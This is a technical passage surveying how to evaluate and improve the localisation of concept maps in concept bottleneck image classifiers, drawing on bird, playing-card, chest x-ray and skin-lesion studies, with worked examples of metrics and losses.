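The bird photographs used by Koh and colleagues come with keypoints, which are single marked points for body parts such as the beak and the throat. Marking a point takes far less work than tracing an outline. A standard measure for such data is the percentage of correct keypoints, or PCK, which comes from research on locating joints and other body parts. Applied to a concept map, it counts a photograph as correct if the map's highest value, at position $m$, is close enough to the keypoint $p$:

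$$\lVert m-p\rVert \le \alpha\,\max(h,w)$$

where $h$ and $w$ are the height and width of a box around the object and $\alpha$ is a chosen tolerance. Suppose the box around a bird measures 200 by 150 pixels and $\alpha$ is 0.1, so the peak may be up to 20 pixels off. If it lies 12 pixels to the right of the beak's keypoint and 9 pixels below it, the distance is $\sqrt{144+81}=15$, and the photograph counts as correct. At 24 and 18 pixels, the distance is 30 and it does not.

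The tolerance has to account for the size of the grid cells. SIAM's cells are about 33 pixels wide, so the centre of a cell can be 23 pixels away from a point inside the same cell. With a tolerance of 20 pixels, a map that peaks in the correct cell could still fail.

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a box instead of a circle. They enlarge the concept's map to the size of the image, centre a box of fixed size on the peak and check whether the box contains the part that the concept refers to. With $I_c$ for the images that contain concept $c$, $r_c(x)$ for the labelled region of the part and $B_c(x)$ for the box, their concept trustworthiness score is

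$$S = \frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{|I_c|}\sum_{x\in I_c}\mathbf 1\big[r_c(x)\subseteq B_c(x)\big]$$

If the region is a single keypoint and the box is 60 pixels wide and high, the keypoint must be within 30 pixels of the peak both horizontally and vertically. Each concept counts equally, however many photographs show it. Huang and colleagues also crop the birds and scale them to the same size, because on a small bird the boxes for head and belly would overlap and a misplaced peak could pass the check.

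Most concept bottleneck models produce no maps, so their concepts are checked with Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's activation maps by how strongly the concept score responds to each. Earlier models did badly in these checks. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* reports that most concepts of standard models fail this test on eight different networks. A concept can fail either because its score depends on the wrong part of the bird or because Grad-CAM misrepresents what the score depends on. The second cause would not arise with SIAM's maps, since the network computes them itself and uses them for its prediction.

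A map that passes may still be wrong. A map for the forehead can peak there and be nearly as high on the tail. The score also ignores photographs without the concept, where any strong peak would be a mistake. Some peaks will also pass by luck. In photographs cropped to the bird, a peak fixed at the centre would probably do well for the wings and belly, so it would be useful to report its score, as Choe and colleagues did for their central blob.

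### Hiding parts of the photograph

A concept map can peak in exactly the right place even if the concept score does not depend on what is there, because the cell's large receptive field also covers the surroundings. To test for this dependence, researchers change the pixels and recompute the concept score. Setting values in the concept map itself to zero, as Losch and colleagues did when they deleted the building concepts, shows how much the map affects the final prediction, but not which pixels produced the values.

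Huang and colleagues chose one photograph to illustrate how an ordinary concept bottleneck model can predict a concept while barely relying on the body part it describes. The model gave "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4%, which fell only to 82.7% when they removed the bird's head from the photograph. The Grad-CAM map for this concept was concentrated on the bird's underside.

Logits are often better than probabilities for such comparisons. The sigmoid flattens out near 0 and 1, so a fall from 0.999 to 0.99 looks negligible even though the logit drops by 2.3. In the forehead example the logit fell from 1.85 to 1.56, which is a small change on either scale.

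One can also do the reverse and hide everything except the region. For a "road" channel, the results might be as follows.

| Change to the photograph | The channel relies on the road | The channel relies on the surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the road | Large drop | Little change |
| Hide an equal area elsewhere | Little change | Some drop, depending on the area |
| Hide everything except the road | Little change | Large drop |

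Real channels can fall between the two columns. If the road and the cars on it are each enough to produce a high score, hiding either one changes the score little, and someone who hid only the road would wrongly conclude that the channel ignores it. Showing only the road would correct this mistake, because the score would still be high.

#### Artefacts

The main weakness of masking is that the mask itself can affect the network's score. A black patch over a bird's head adds a colour and sharp edges, and may raise the score for "black crown". A mask that follows the outline of the head still shows the head's shape and position. The network has probably never been trained on masked photographs, so its score may fall simply because the image is unusual.

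Other ways of filling the gap have their own problems. Blurring removes texture but leaves much of the colour, so it is nearly useless for testing "grey forehead". A program that fills the gap with realistic pixels avoids the strange edges, but it bases them on the surroundings and may well paint a new stretch of road where the old one was. Hiding everything outside the region is more drastic, because it makes most of the image artificial.

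Masking an equally large area elsewhere in the image shows how much of the drop in a concept's score comes from the mask itself. Repeating the test with different fills also helps. A gentler test alters the region but keeps its shape. If we recolour a black wing red, the score for "black wing" should fall, the score for "red wing" should rise and the scores for head concepts should stay the same.

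Some benchmarks also mask the training images and retrain the network, so that its training data includes masked images. Losch and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation and has to be repeated for every model. The retrained network also differs from the one whose maps were being checked. For a concept such as "rugged", it is also hard to decide which pixels to mask.

### Importance, existence and location

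The tests so far check one concept at a time, but users mostly see the few concepts that contributed most to a prediction. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose three measures for these concepts and apply them to post hoc concept bottleneck models. Such a model keeps a trained network fixed and scores each concept with the weights of a linear classifier, as Arendsen and colleagues did, but it also predicts the class from a weighted sum of these scores. Each classifier learns from about 100 images with the concept and a similar number without it. The benchmark uses a ResNet-18 and the bird photographs, with 112 concepts and 200 species.

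#### Importance for a species

The concept global importance metric compares the model's weights with what people know about the species. Each concept has 200 weights, one per species, and 200 labels, which record how much the concept applies to each species. The metric is the cosine similarity of the two lists, so it lies between −1 and 1. Aysel and colleagues expected values near 1, but the values varied widely and many were below 0. For example, "black eye" scored −0.63.

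These low values are weaker evidence than they seem. The model is a softmax classifier, so adding the same number to a concept's weights for every species changes the cosine similarity but not the predictions. For example, if three species have the labels 1, 1 and 0 and the weights −1, −2 and −3, the similarity is −0.57. Adding 3 to each weight raises it to 0.95. Most birds have black eyes, so for that concept the metric mainly reflects the average weight across species, which is arbitrary.

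Aysel and colleagues also compare the labels with each species' average concept scores, and with the products of scores and weights, and again find low values. Comparing with average scores avoids the softmax problem. But the paper's definition of the scores leaves out the constant of each linear classifier, so the scores' zero point is somewhat arbitrary too.

#### Existence in the photograph

The concept existence metric is the share of the most important concepts that are present in the photograph, according to its labels. The result depends strongly on how importance is defined.

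| Ranking of the concepts | Top concept present | Top five present |
|---|---|---|
| By concept score | 84.3% | 77.2% |
| By weight for the predicted species | 39.2% | 37.1% |
| By score times weight | 49.3% | 41.2% |

Aysel and colleagues base their argument on the last row, because a concept's score times its weight is the amount it adds to the prediction. The concept ranked most important by this product is missing from about half of the photographs. Even when the bird is classified correctly, that concept is present only 55.4% of the time. The top concept for an American redstart, which has a black throat, was "white throat".

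The network may not have detected a white throat there. If a concept has a negative score and a negative weight, their product is positive, so the lack of a white throat may have raised the redstart's score. "Black throat" was also among the top five, which fits this explanation. For a brown pelican, all five top concepts were absent, including "yellow nape" and a bill shorter than the head, and the lack of a short bill is sensible evidence for a pelican. The first row of the table also supports this interpretation, since the concepts with the highest scores are usually present. Similarly, in SIAM, the absence of metal raises beauty scores. Listing "white throat" as a reason for identifying a black-throated bird is still misleading, but the fault may lie in how the explanation is presented rather than in how the model detects concepts.

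#### Location

For the concept location metric, Aysel and colleagues apply each concept's weights to the activation maps before pooling, which produces a map for that concept. They mark the map's highest values until the marked area covers a fixed share of the image, then check whether the keypoint of the relevant body part falls inside it. The dataset has keypoints for 12 body parts. They could assign 89 of the 112 concepts to one of these parts, and left out those that describe the bird's overall size, shape or colour. The second column below shows the result expected if the keypoints were spread evenly over the image.

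| Share of the image marked | Expected by chance | Top concept by score times weight | Top concept by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 8.3% | 13.3% | 14.9% |
| 1/4 | 25% | 33.4% | 39.2% |
| 1/2 | 50% | 59.0% | 54.5% |

The maps are hardly better than chance, and even this comparison overstates how well they locate their concepts. Keypoints always lie on the bird, so a map that only located the bird would beat the second column without distinguishing a leg from a crown. Some maps did roughly that. The map for "grey leg" on a nuthatch covered the whole body, while a map for "blue crown" highlighted the area around the leg.

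Concepts missing from the photographs do not explain the failure, because the results are similar in the last column, where the top concept is present in 84% of photographs. Missing concepts do make the third column hard to interpret, since there is no reason to expect a map for "white throat" to peak on a black throat.

Aysel and colleagues describe their metrics as sanity checks, which do not measure how useful an explanation is. They note that post hoc models are meant to need few resources, and expect a bottleneck trained on concept labels for each image to do better on these metrics. That seems likely for existence but less certain for location, because the standard models in Huang and colleagues' benchmark were trained on concept labels and most of their concepts still failed.

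## Why a correct concept score can come from the wrong region

Training on concept labels rewards a network for the right answer, regardless of which part of the photograph it used. A network can therefore give a bird the correct score for "black tail" based on its head. This can happen because heads and tails appear in the same photographs, because every photograph of a species has the same labels, or because each cell of a late layer depends on most of the image.

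### Context that predicts the label better than the object

When the sky accompanied every tree in the earlier example, the tree map became as strong on the sky as on the tree. In their 2020 conference paper, Choe and colleagues prove a more general result. They treat a photograph as a collection of patches, each showing one of a limited number of cues, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet, water or sky. Let $M$ be the cue in a patch, and let $Y=1$ if the photograph contains a duck. The map scores each patch by $p(Y=1\mid M)$, the probability that a photograph contains a duck given the cue in one of its patches. The proof assumes that this probability is exact, although a real network can only estimate it.

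The lemma says that a threshold separating the duck's patches from all others exists if and only if

$$\frac{p(Y=1\mid M^{\text{fg}})}{p(Y=1\mid M^{\text{bg}})}\ \ge\ 1$$

for every cue $M^{\text{fg}}$ on the duck and every cue $M^{\text{bg}}$ in the background, leaving aside cases that have probability zero. The proof is short. If every duck cue scores at least as high as every background cue, the threshold fits between them. If some background cue scores higher than some duck cue, any threshold low enough to include the duck cue also includes the background cue.

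Choe and colleagues illustrate this with a duck's feet, which appear in photographs of ducks much less often than water does. The table uses invented numbers for a set of photographs, half of which contain ducks.

| Cue | Share of patches in duck photographs | Share of patches in other photographs | Probability of a duck, given the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck's head | 5% | 0.2% | 0.96 |
| Water | 40% | 10% | 0.80 |
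| Webbed feet | 2% | 1% | 0.67 |

A threshold of 0.9 marks only the head. Lowering it to 0.6 adds the feet, but also all the water. If water instead filled 30% of the patches in the other photographs, its probability would fall to 0.57, and a threshold of 0.6 would mark only the head and feet. Choe and colleagues recommend adding photographs of water without ducks and more photographs in which the feet are visible.

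They explain the failure by the abundance of water in duck photographs, but it also depends on other birds having webbed feet. If webbed feet appeared only in photographs with ducks, the probability of a duck given feet would be 1, however rarely the feet were visible, and no background cue could predict ducks better. A concept map is therefore most likely to highlight the wrong region when a patch of the object, seen by itself, could belong to many other things, as is often true of textures and small parts.

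The paper also concludes that no method trained on image-level labels could mark the object correctly in such a case. This goes further than the lemma, which covers only maps that score each patch by this one probability. Average pooling fits the weights of all the cues together, so its map only approximates that score. A method with some knowledge of duck shapes might also do better. For SIAM, the lemma is best read as a warning about particular concepts. A pole or a strip of sky above a street may predict "wire" better than a few dark pixels do, in which case a threshold that keeps the wire will also keep the pole or the sky.

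### Labels that apply to a whole species

Koh and colleagues give every image of a bird species the same concept labels, so any mark that identifies the species predicts all of its concepts, even those for parts that the photograph does not show.

Suppose ten photographs show a species with a black tail. The head is visible in all ten and the tail in six. The class-level label for "black tail" is positive for all ten, while an instance-level label is positive only for the six that show the tail.

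| What the "black tail" channel detects | Correct with class-level labels | Correct with instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| The black tail | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The head of this species | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Class-level labels penalise the channel that detects tails. Instance-level labels favour it, although the head remains a useful clue.

Saralajew and colleagues found that the two kinds of label agree for about 82% of all image-concept pairs in the real data, and for about 84% when only the annotations with the highest certainty are kept, roughly 55% of the total. In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the annotator saw the concept but the class-level label marked it as absent, so hidden parts are not the main reason for disagreement. This happens, for instance, when a minority of a species has different plumage.

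A network that reproduced the annotators' per-image labels perfectly would score only 82% on the class-level labels, yet standard concept bottleneck models reach about 95%. Saralajew and colleagues infer that these models must predict some concepts from visual features that identify the species. This is probably right, but the size of the gap is uncertain because some of the disagreements between the two sets of labels are annotators' mistakes. Standard models trained on the per-image labels agreed with the class-level labels in 84% of cases and with the per-image labels in only 80%. If the per-image labels accurately recorded what each photograph shows, one would expect the models to agree with them more often than with the class-level labels.

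SIAM's instance-level labels avoid the extreme form of this problem, but some of its concepts come close. For example, anything that identifies a mountain landscape predicts "hiking".

### Cells that depend on the rest of the photograph

Co-occurrence and class-level labels affect which evidence a network uses. A large receptive field can also keep the map from showing where that evidence is. If the cell over a bird's wing has a high value because of the head, the map will still pass a check against the wing's keypoint.

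In a feature map, a cell's place in the grid gives its position, and its channels describe what is there. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) reports that the channels also contain position. In one test, a network received images laid out on a grid and had to identify a location from the pooled channels alone. It could still do this even though average pooling had removed the feature map's grid. Shuffling the channels removed much of this ability but affected object recognition far less.

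If, for example, one channel responds mainly to objects on the left of an image and another to objects on the right, their means show which side an object is on. Pooling discards the arrangement of the cells, but not the position information already in their values.

A concept channel is a weighted sum of channels that carry position information, so it could use position as evidence. A "clouds" map might have high values in its upper rows partly because of their position, which would look like good localisation in most landscapes. The experiments used standard networks such as ResNet-18 without concept labels, so they show that position information is available but not how much a concept map would use it.

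### Evidence from networks without concept maps

The next three studies tested concept bottleneck models without concept maps, so their results apply to SIAM only by analogy. They show what a network can learn to rely on when it is trained with concept labels, and any map built from the same features could have the same fault.

#### Saliency maps of bird concepts

Margeloiu and colleagues computed saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a score, for the bird concepts of two bottleneck models. One model had learned concepts and species together, while the other had learned its concepts separately. Both models predicted the concepts correctly in the examples shown, but the maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird in both models, and the maps for "leg color" did not highlight the leg under any of three saliency methods.

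The result for the separately trained model matters most because its concept scores were trained without the species loss, so joint training cannot be the only cause. The class-level labels can still explain the result, since they contain information about the species.

The evidence is limited to a few photographs, with no measurements. The map for "wing pattern" is also an average of separate maps for solid, spotted and striped wings, which could spread it over a larger area. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that existing saliency methods may be unsuited to concept bottlenecks, so a network that used the wing correctly might still produce a misleading map.

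#### Changing pixels outside the region

Changing the photograph avoids this dependence on saliency methods. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) began with artificial images. Each image had one to eight positions, with a triangle or a square at each, and the concepts recorded which shape was where. The researchers chose the shapes independently, so the shape at one position gave no information about the shapes at the others.

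For each concept $c$, they kept the pixels of its own shape fixed and searched for the change elsewhere that moved the predicted probability $p_c$ the most. They called the average over the $k$ concepts locality leakage:

$$\frac1k\sum_{c=1}^{k}\ \max_{x'}\ \big|\,p_c(x')-p_c(x)\,\big|$$

Here $x'$ is any image that matches $x$ within the region of concept $c$. A value of 0 means that pixels outside this region don't affect the prediction, and a value of 1 means that they can completely reverse it. Every network predicted all the concepts correctly, yet the values were at least 0.4, and above 0.9 for networks with seven layers. The concept scores still depended on the other shapes, even though there was no useful correlation to exploit.

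Leakage still rose with depth when Raman and colleagues gave all the networks the same receptive field, and they conclude that depth is mainly responsible. The comparison establishes that depth has an effect, but it provides less evidence about the effect of the receptive field, which they did not vary at a fixed depth.

The search also allows any pixel values, including patterns that no photograph contains. The researchers got a different result from a less extreme test, in which they covered either the concept's own region or an unrelated concept's region and recorded the average change in the predicted probability.

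| Images | Own region covered | Unrelated region covered |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Photographs with ten kinds of object (COCO) | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |

On the artificial images, the seven-layer network relied mostly on the right shape, although contrived pixels elsewhere could override it. On the birds, covering the relevant part had almost the same effect as covering a different part. The ranking of the datasets fits the co-occurrence explanation, since the shapes appeared independently, everyday objects are partly correlated, and the parts of a bird always appear together. But the datasets also differ in many other ways.

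The small changes on the birds are partly an effect of averaging, because most of the 112 concepts are absent from any one bird, and covering a part need not alter a probability already near 0. But averaging cannot fully explain them, because even large masks over the tail changed the prediction little for tail concepts that the network predicted with at least 75% confidence. The general result was also the same when the masks used average pixel values instead of black.

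Raman and colleagues support the role of correlated labels with a theorem. Suppose that $s$ other concepts each have a value that predicts concept $c$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and that each takes this value in at least a share $\beta$ of images. They show that a predictor can then work out $c$ from those concepts alone, with an error of at most

$$\alpha+(1-\beta)^s$$

With $\alpha=0.05$, $\beta=0.3$ and $s=10$, the bound is 0.078, so the predictor would be right at least 92% of the time without using the concept's own region. The second term is the chance that none of the ten concepts takes its informative value, and it has this form only if they vary independently. Ten concepts that always occur together would be no more helpful than one. The theorem proves only that such a predictor exists, and training may not find it.

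The researchers therefore tested the effect of more varied training labels. They trained models on 25% to 100% of the concept combinations in each dataset, then measured how much a concept's score could differ between images with the same true label. Training on more combinations made the scores more consistent on artificial shapes, COCO and birds. But leaving out combinations also left out their images, so part of the improvement may come from having more training data.

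#### Playing cards and chest x-rays

In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues separated the effects of label combinations and wrong labels. They generated images of three playing cards, with one concept per card, and trained networks to name the poker hand. Every label was correct and every labelled card was visible. In one version, they drew the three cards at random from all 52. Another version was balanced across the types of hand, and some cards appeared together more often. A class-level version had six types of hand, each always made of the same three cards.

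The researchers used a saliency method to measure how the positive evidence for a card was divided between that card and the other two. With three cards, an uninformative map would put about a third on each. A network trained without concept labels put between 30% and 40% on the right card. For the two versions with varied combinations, the share was mostly between 70% and 80%.

With class-level hands, the networks identified the cards with 99.99% accuracy, but the share was low for most cards because of how the hands were labelled. The two and four of hearts appear only in the straight flush and always together, so the network cannot use the labels to tell them apart. The four of clubs and the four of spades each appear in two types of hand, alongside different cards in each, and the network did use the right card for these.

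The five of clubs appears in only one type of hand, a pair, alongside the five of diamonds and the ten of hearts. The network's score for the five of clubs relied mostly on the correct card, but its scores for the other two cards also drew on the five of clubs. Because that card identifies the hand, the network used it as evidence for every card in the hand, much as a network can use a bird's head as evidence for the bird's other parts. The labels in this example are correct, so even accurate class-level labels can lead a network to use the wrong region.

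Chest x-rays gave weaker results. The networks learned 13 concepts, such as "fracture" and "pleural effusion", from labels that a program extracted from radiology reports. When networks were trained on the original labels for each image, their saliency maps differed between concepts and, in the examples shown, mostly fell within regions radiologists had outlined. Training on a class-level version of the data produced maps that highlighted similar areas for every concept.

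Even with the original labels, the average share of positive evidence inside the outlines stayed below 40% for every concept, and the class-level version did better for some concepts. Furby and colleagues suggest that a single region used for every concept will be the right one for a few of them by chance. The class-level versions also contained far fewer images, between 636 and 44,974 compared with over 223,000, so the label combinations were not the only difference. The cards are much better evidence that varied labels help, but they are an easier test because every card has clear edges and looks the same each time.

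### Bird concepts from small patches

All of these networks could combine information from the whole image. Saralajew and colleagues removed that possibility by using the small-patch network from their leakage experiments, a BagNet-33, in which every feature depends on a patch of 33×33 pixels. The images were 224-pixel-wide crops around the bird, so a patch covers about 2% of the area. Unlike the models in the previous studies, this network produces a map for each concept, so its results are the most direct evidence about SIAM.

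For each concept $c$ and position $(u,v)$, the network computes a list of numbers $z_c(u,v)$ from the patch and compares it with a learned list $q_c$. The concept score is the highest cosine similarity anywhere in the image:

$$s_c=\max_{u,v}\ \cos\big(z_c(u,v),\,q_c\big)$$

Max pooling makes the score equal to the value of a single cell, which depends on a single patch. The researchers could therefore trace each score to the exact patch that produced it, without a saliency method. This isn't possible with SIAM's averaged scores.

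Two versions of the network were trained only on concepts, one with class-level labels and the other with the original label for each photograph. Neither was trained on the positions of body parts. If the receptive field were the only reason for misplaced evidence, the peaks should have been in the correct places in both versions.

#### Where the peaks fell

The audit measured location by the percentage of correct keypoints (PCK), with a tolerance of 0.15. The paper describes this distance as a fraction of the diagonal of the bird's box, but its formula divides by the image width, 224 pixels. The tolerance is therefore about 34 pixels, roughly the width of one patch. A random peak would fall within this distance of a keypoint in the middle of the image about 10% of the time.

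The test included a concept in a photograph only if the concept was present, the annotator's certainty was at least 3 out of 4, the network had predicted the concept and the keypoint was visible. It excluded concepts for overall size, shape and main colour because they had no keypoint. This left about 68,000 photograph-concept pairs for the class-level network and 77,000 for the instance-level one.

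| Part that the concept describes | Class-level labels | Instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| **All pairs** | **0.42** | **0.48** |

Head concepts were 4.4 times as likely as body concepts to peak in the right place with class-level labels, but only 1.3 times as likely with instance-level labels. The overall improvement from 0.42 to 0.48 hides most of this change, because body and wing concepts improved greatly while head concepts got worse. The overall comparison is also less reliable than the comparison by part. Each network's own predictions helped determine which pairs counted, and a different mix of head and body concepts could shift the total by several points. The changes for each part are probably too large to be explained this way.

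These results cover only concepts that the network predicted correctly. A correct score for a body concept therefore came from the wrong location four times out of five, even though the network could not have combined the body with anything outside the patch. Restricting the receptive field makes such errors visible but does not prevent them.

A second test used concepts that share a description but refer to different parts, such as "white throat" and "white belly". It measured how often the activation map's peak was closer to the right part than to the competing one. Guessing would score 0.5. The class-level network scored 0.519, and the instance-level network, which had labels for each photograph, scored only 0.569.

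#### Whether the evidence came from the head

The ratio of 4.4 compares head concepts with body concepts. It does not by itself establish that body concepts were read from the head, because a misplaced peak could lie on a leg or a branch. Saralajew and colleagues also looked at the highest-scoring patches for a few concepts. Under class-level labels, these patches were often on the head, even for concepts of other parts. The researchers also blurred parts of the bird and measured how much the concept scores, which range from −1 to 1, changed.

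Blurring the part that a concept describes lowered the class-level network's score by 0.437 on average. The reported differences imply that a random mask lowered it by about 0.08 and a mask over an unrelated part by about 0.28. Blurring an unrelated part of the bird therefore lowered the score more than three times as much as blurring a random area. This would be expected if many concept scores depended on another part of the bird, although the average does not identify which part.

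Scores for head concepts fell by 0.755 when the head was blurred, while scores for other concepts fell by only 0.135 when their own parts were blurred. Saralajew and colleagues take this as further evidence that the network uses the head as a substitute for other parts. Blurring may exaggerate the difference, because it destroys the fine detail of a bill or an eye but leaves most of the colour of a breast or a wing. The evidence for this substitution is still strong when combined with the positions of the peaks and the selected patches. The head best distinguishes many species, and training on class-level labels favours whatever distinguishes the species.

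The blurring test was repeated on a concept embedding model with access to the whole image. Blurring the relevant part lowered its concept probabilities by only 0.034, compared with about 0.017 for a random mask, yet changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. This model has no comparable concept maps and its scores are on a different scale, so the fall cannot be compared directly with that of the model tested earlier. Within this model, the relevant part mattered more to the species prediction than to the concept meant to describe it.

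#### What instance-level labels did not fix

Tail and leg concepts stayed at or below chance with both kinds of label. The researchers mention the parts' small size, their position at the edge of the bird and the coarseness of the grid as possible reasons. The grid is unlikely to matter much, since neighbouring patches are 8 pixels apart and the tolerance is 34. Small size could matter in the way the lemma describes, because a dark patch of tail looks like many other dark patches, while a head with the right markings nearly always belongs to the right species. The per-image labels contain the same kind of error. In one photograph that shows only a bird's head, the annotator also marked body and tail concepts.

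The network with better localisation had lower concept accuracy, so choosing between the two networks by accuracy would have selected the one with worse maps. The network trained on instance-level labels predicted 74.8% of the per-image labels correctly. The one trained on class-level labels predicted 80.0% of the same labels correctly, although it located the evidence for bodies and wings much less well. Class-level labels average out individual annotators' mistakes, and a bird's head is a reliable guide to what an annotator will report about the rest of the bird.

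## Methods that keep a concept map on the right region

Labelling every photograph separately moves some concepts closer to the right body part, and patch-limited features show which patch a score came from, but neither provides the network with a concept's location. Outlining every concept by hand would do so. Few projects can afford this, so researchers have looked for cheaper sources of location information. Some assume that a concept occupies one small area. Others use a segmentation network, a vision-language model or a few dozen photographs with marked body parts.

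### Keeping the map compact

Xu, Xian and colleagues (2020), in *Attribute Prototype Network for Zero-Shot Learning*, use the assumption that a concept is compact. Their network has a learned list of numbers for each concept, called a prototype, and compares it with the features of every cell. This produces a similarity map. The highest value of the map is the concept's score, and an additional loss penalises maps that spread away from this peak. If the peak of concept $c$ is in row $i_c$ and column $j_c$, a penalty of this kind can take the form

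$$L=\sum_c\sum_{i,j}M_c(i,j)\,\big[(i-i_c)^2+(j-j_c)^2\big]$$

In a row with the values 4, 1, 0 and 1, the peak adds nothing to the penalty, its neighbour adds 1 and the last cell adds 9. Training therefore removes distant values first.

The compactness penalty is 0 for any map with a single non-zero cell, even if that cell is in the wrong place. Compactness makes a map easier to read, but getting the peak into the right region still depends on the concept labels. In the small-patch network of Saralajew and colleagues, most body concepts peaked in the wrong place, and narrower maps would not have corrected this.

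#### A mask that shrinks during training

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Your Concepts*, turn the same assumption into a module that designers can add to an existing concept bottleneck model. The module finds the highest cell of each concept map and multiplies the map by a mask centred there:

$$m_c(i,j)=\exp\Big(-\frac{(i-i_c)^2+(j-j_c)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

The concept score is the mean of the masked map. Another loss, the mean squared difference between the original map and the masked one, pushes values outside the mask towards 0.

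Training starts without a mask. The mask is then introduced, wide enough to cover the whole image, and $\sigma$ falls along a cosine curve until only a small area remains. If $\sigma$ starts at 10 cells and ends at 1, a cell three steps from the peak keeps 96% of its value at first, 86% halfway through and 1% at the end. The slow start probably matters for location as well as for stable training. Early peaks can be arbitrary, as with max pooling, and a wide mask lets other cells keep contributing until one of them overtakes the early peak.

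On the bird photographs, Wan and colleagues used keypoints to check the 278 of 312 concepts that describe a body part. The keypoint alignment error fell from 6.892 without the module to 0.959 with it. This error is the discrepancy between a map and the same map masked around the true keypoint, not a distance, so it can fall when a map becomes narrower, even if the peak stays in the wrong place.

For example, suppose a map has four cells, the keypoint is in the first, the mask keeps only that cell, and the error is the sum of squared differences. The map (2,2,2,2) has an error of 12, because three cells lie outside the mask and each adds 4. The map (0,0,0,2) has an error of 4, although it misses the keypoint. The total activation of the maps also fell by a third, which lowers the error further. The example maps in the paper look more precise, and in a study with 20 participants, satisfaction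 with the explanations rose from 0.153 to 0.317. But the alignment error does not measure how often the peaks moved to the correct part. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their module may struggle with fine-grained images and misleading correlations, the conditions under which the bird concepts went wrong.

Accuracy on the final task suffers little. With a ResNet-18, the model identified 76.1% of the birds, compared with 76.7% for an ordinary network. The drop was larger on ImageNet, from 76.4% to 73.6%, while accuracy on Places365 rose slightly. These comparisons measure the bottleneck and the masks together, so the masks alone may reduce accuracy even less.

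#### "Natural light" and other concepts without a place

SUN Attributes includes "natural light", which is not confined to a small region of a photograph. Suppose its map has the value 2.2 in all of the 121 cells that SIAM averages, which gives a probability of 0.90. A mask with $\sigma=1$ reduces the cells' total weight to that of about six cells, so the mean falls to 0.11 and the probability to 0.53. To restore the original score, the remaining cells would need values of about 42.

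Training can produce such a spike if the network learns to detect a small area that usually accompanies natural light, such as a patch of bright sky. The concept score may then remain accurate while the map places the light in one corner. The bird examples in Wan and colleagues' paper include "size: medium", which no single spot can show, and their canoe example includes "surrounding water". They regard nearly all concepts as local but accept that this may not hold for backgrounds, and they suggest more flexible mask sizes. A telegraph wire would cause a different problem, because it is thin but may cross the whole photograph.

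Adding the module to SIAM would also make it harder to represent absent concepts, whose maps need means well below 0. The mask loss pulls the outer cells towards 0, which makes them higher than any negative peak. The mask then moves to those cells, and the concept loss pushes them down again.

### Keeping the map on the object

In *Coherent Concept-based Explanations in Medical Image*, Patrício, Neves and Teixeira (2023) assume only that every concept lies somewhere on the object. They diagnose melanoma from skin photographs using eight concepts, including "irregular streaks" and "blue-whitish veil". Their network extends Wickramanayake and colleagues' guided concept learning, which produced maps that often highlighted healthy skin.

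They first train a segmentation network, DeepLabV3, on a separate dataset in which people have outlined skin lesions. It then produces a lesion mask for every new photograph. The masks serve two purposes. One is hard attention, which means that the researchers blacken all pixels outside the lesion before the concept network receives the image. The other is a coherence loss that keeps the concept maps inside the lesion. They describe this loss as a modified Dice coefficient, a measure of overlap. For a concept map $A_c$ and a lesion mask $S$, a loss based on the standard coefficient is

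$$L=\sum_c\left(1-\frac{2\sum_{i,j}A_c(i,j)\,S(i,j)}{\sum_{i,j}A_c(i,j)+\sum_{i,j}S(i,j)}\right)$$

The formula in the paper multiplies the two totals in the denominator instead of adding them, which may be a misprint.

The choice matters because nobody marked the individual concepts, so every concept has the same target region. Suppose the lesion covers four cells and the streaks occupy one. With the standard version, a map with the value 1 in all four cells has a loss of 0, while a map with a 1 only in the streak cell has a loss of 0.6. Training would push the more precise map to spread over the lesion. With the product, both maps have a loss of 0.5, so the loss does not depend on where in the lesion the activity lies. Neither version helps to find the streaks within the lesion.

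Patrício and colleagues compared the concept maps of three convolutional networks with each other, not with labelled concept positions. For the four concepts with results, the average Dice overlap was between 0.78 and 0.91. They take this as evidence that the locations are consistent, but three networks trained to fill the same lesion mask would also agree, whatever each concept looked like. The example images support the narrower claim that hard attention reduced activity outside the lesion and that adding the coherence loss removed most of the rest.

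Most of the gain in diagnostic accuracy came from blackening the background. On one set of 827 photographs, the earlier method with a DenseNet-201 was 81.7% accurate on the original images and 85.9% on the masked ones. Adding the coherence loss gave 85.7%. A second network showed the same pattern, but a ResNet-101 improved only after the loss was added. Machine-made masks worked about as well as hand-drawn ones.

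A landscape has no single object to confine the maps to. Even in skin images, the method fails if the segmentation network cuts off part of a lesion, because the concept network never receives the missing pixels.

#### Separate masks for separate concepts

In *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, Hou, Xu and Chen (2024) train a classifier on image-level concept labels and use it to generate a rough mask for each concept. These masks then guide the rotation step of concept whitening. One reviewer objected that the masks come from class activation maps, which tend to cover only the most distinctive part of an object. If the classifier has learned to recognise a concept from the wrong region, its mask will cover that wrong region. Hou and colleagues replied that human-drawn masks would be best but that existing datasets lack them. In their tests the generated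 masks worked better than the alternatives, although another reviewer noted that the differences were small and that the test set had only about 150 images.

### Matching regions that look alike

*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* assumes that a concept looks similar wherever it appears and that CLIP can recognise it in a small image patch. The network is a ResNet-50 with a 7×7 grid. For each cell, the researchers crop the corresponding patch of the photograph, 56 pixels wide for the bird images, and use CLIP to compare it with the text of every concept. They need no human concept labels.

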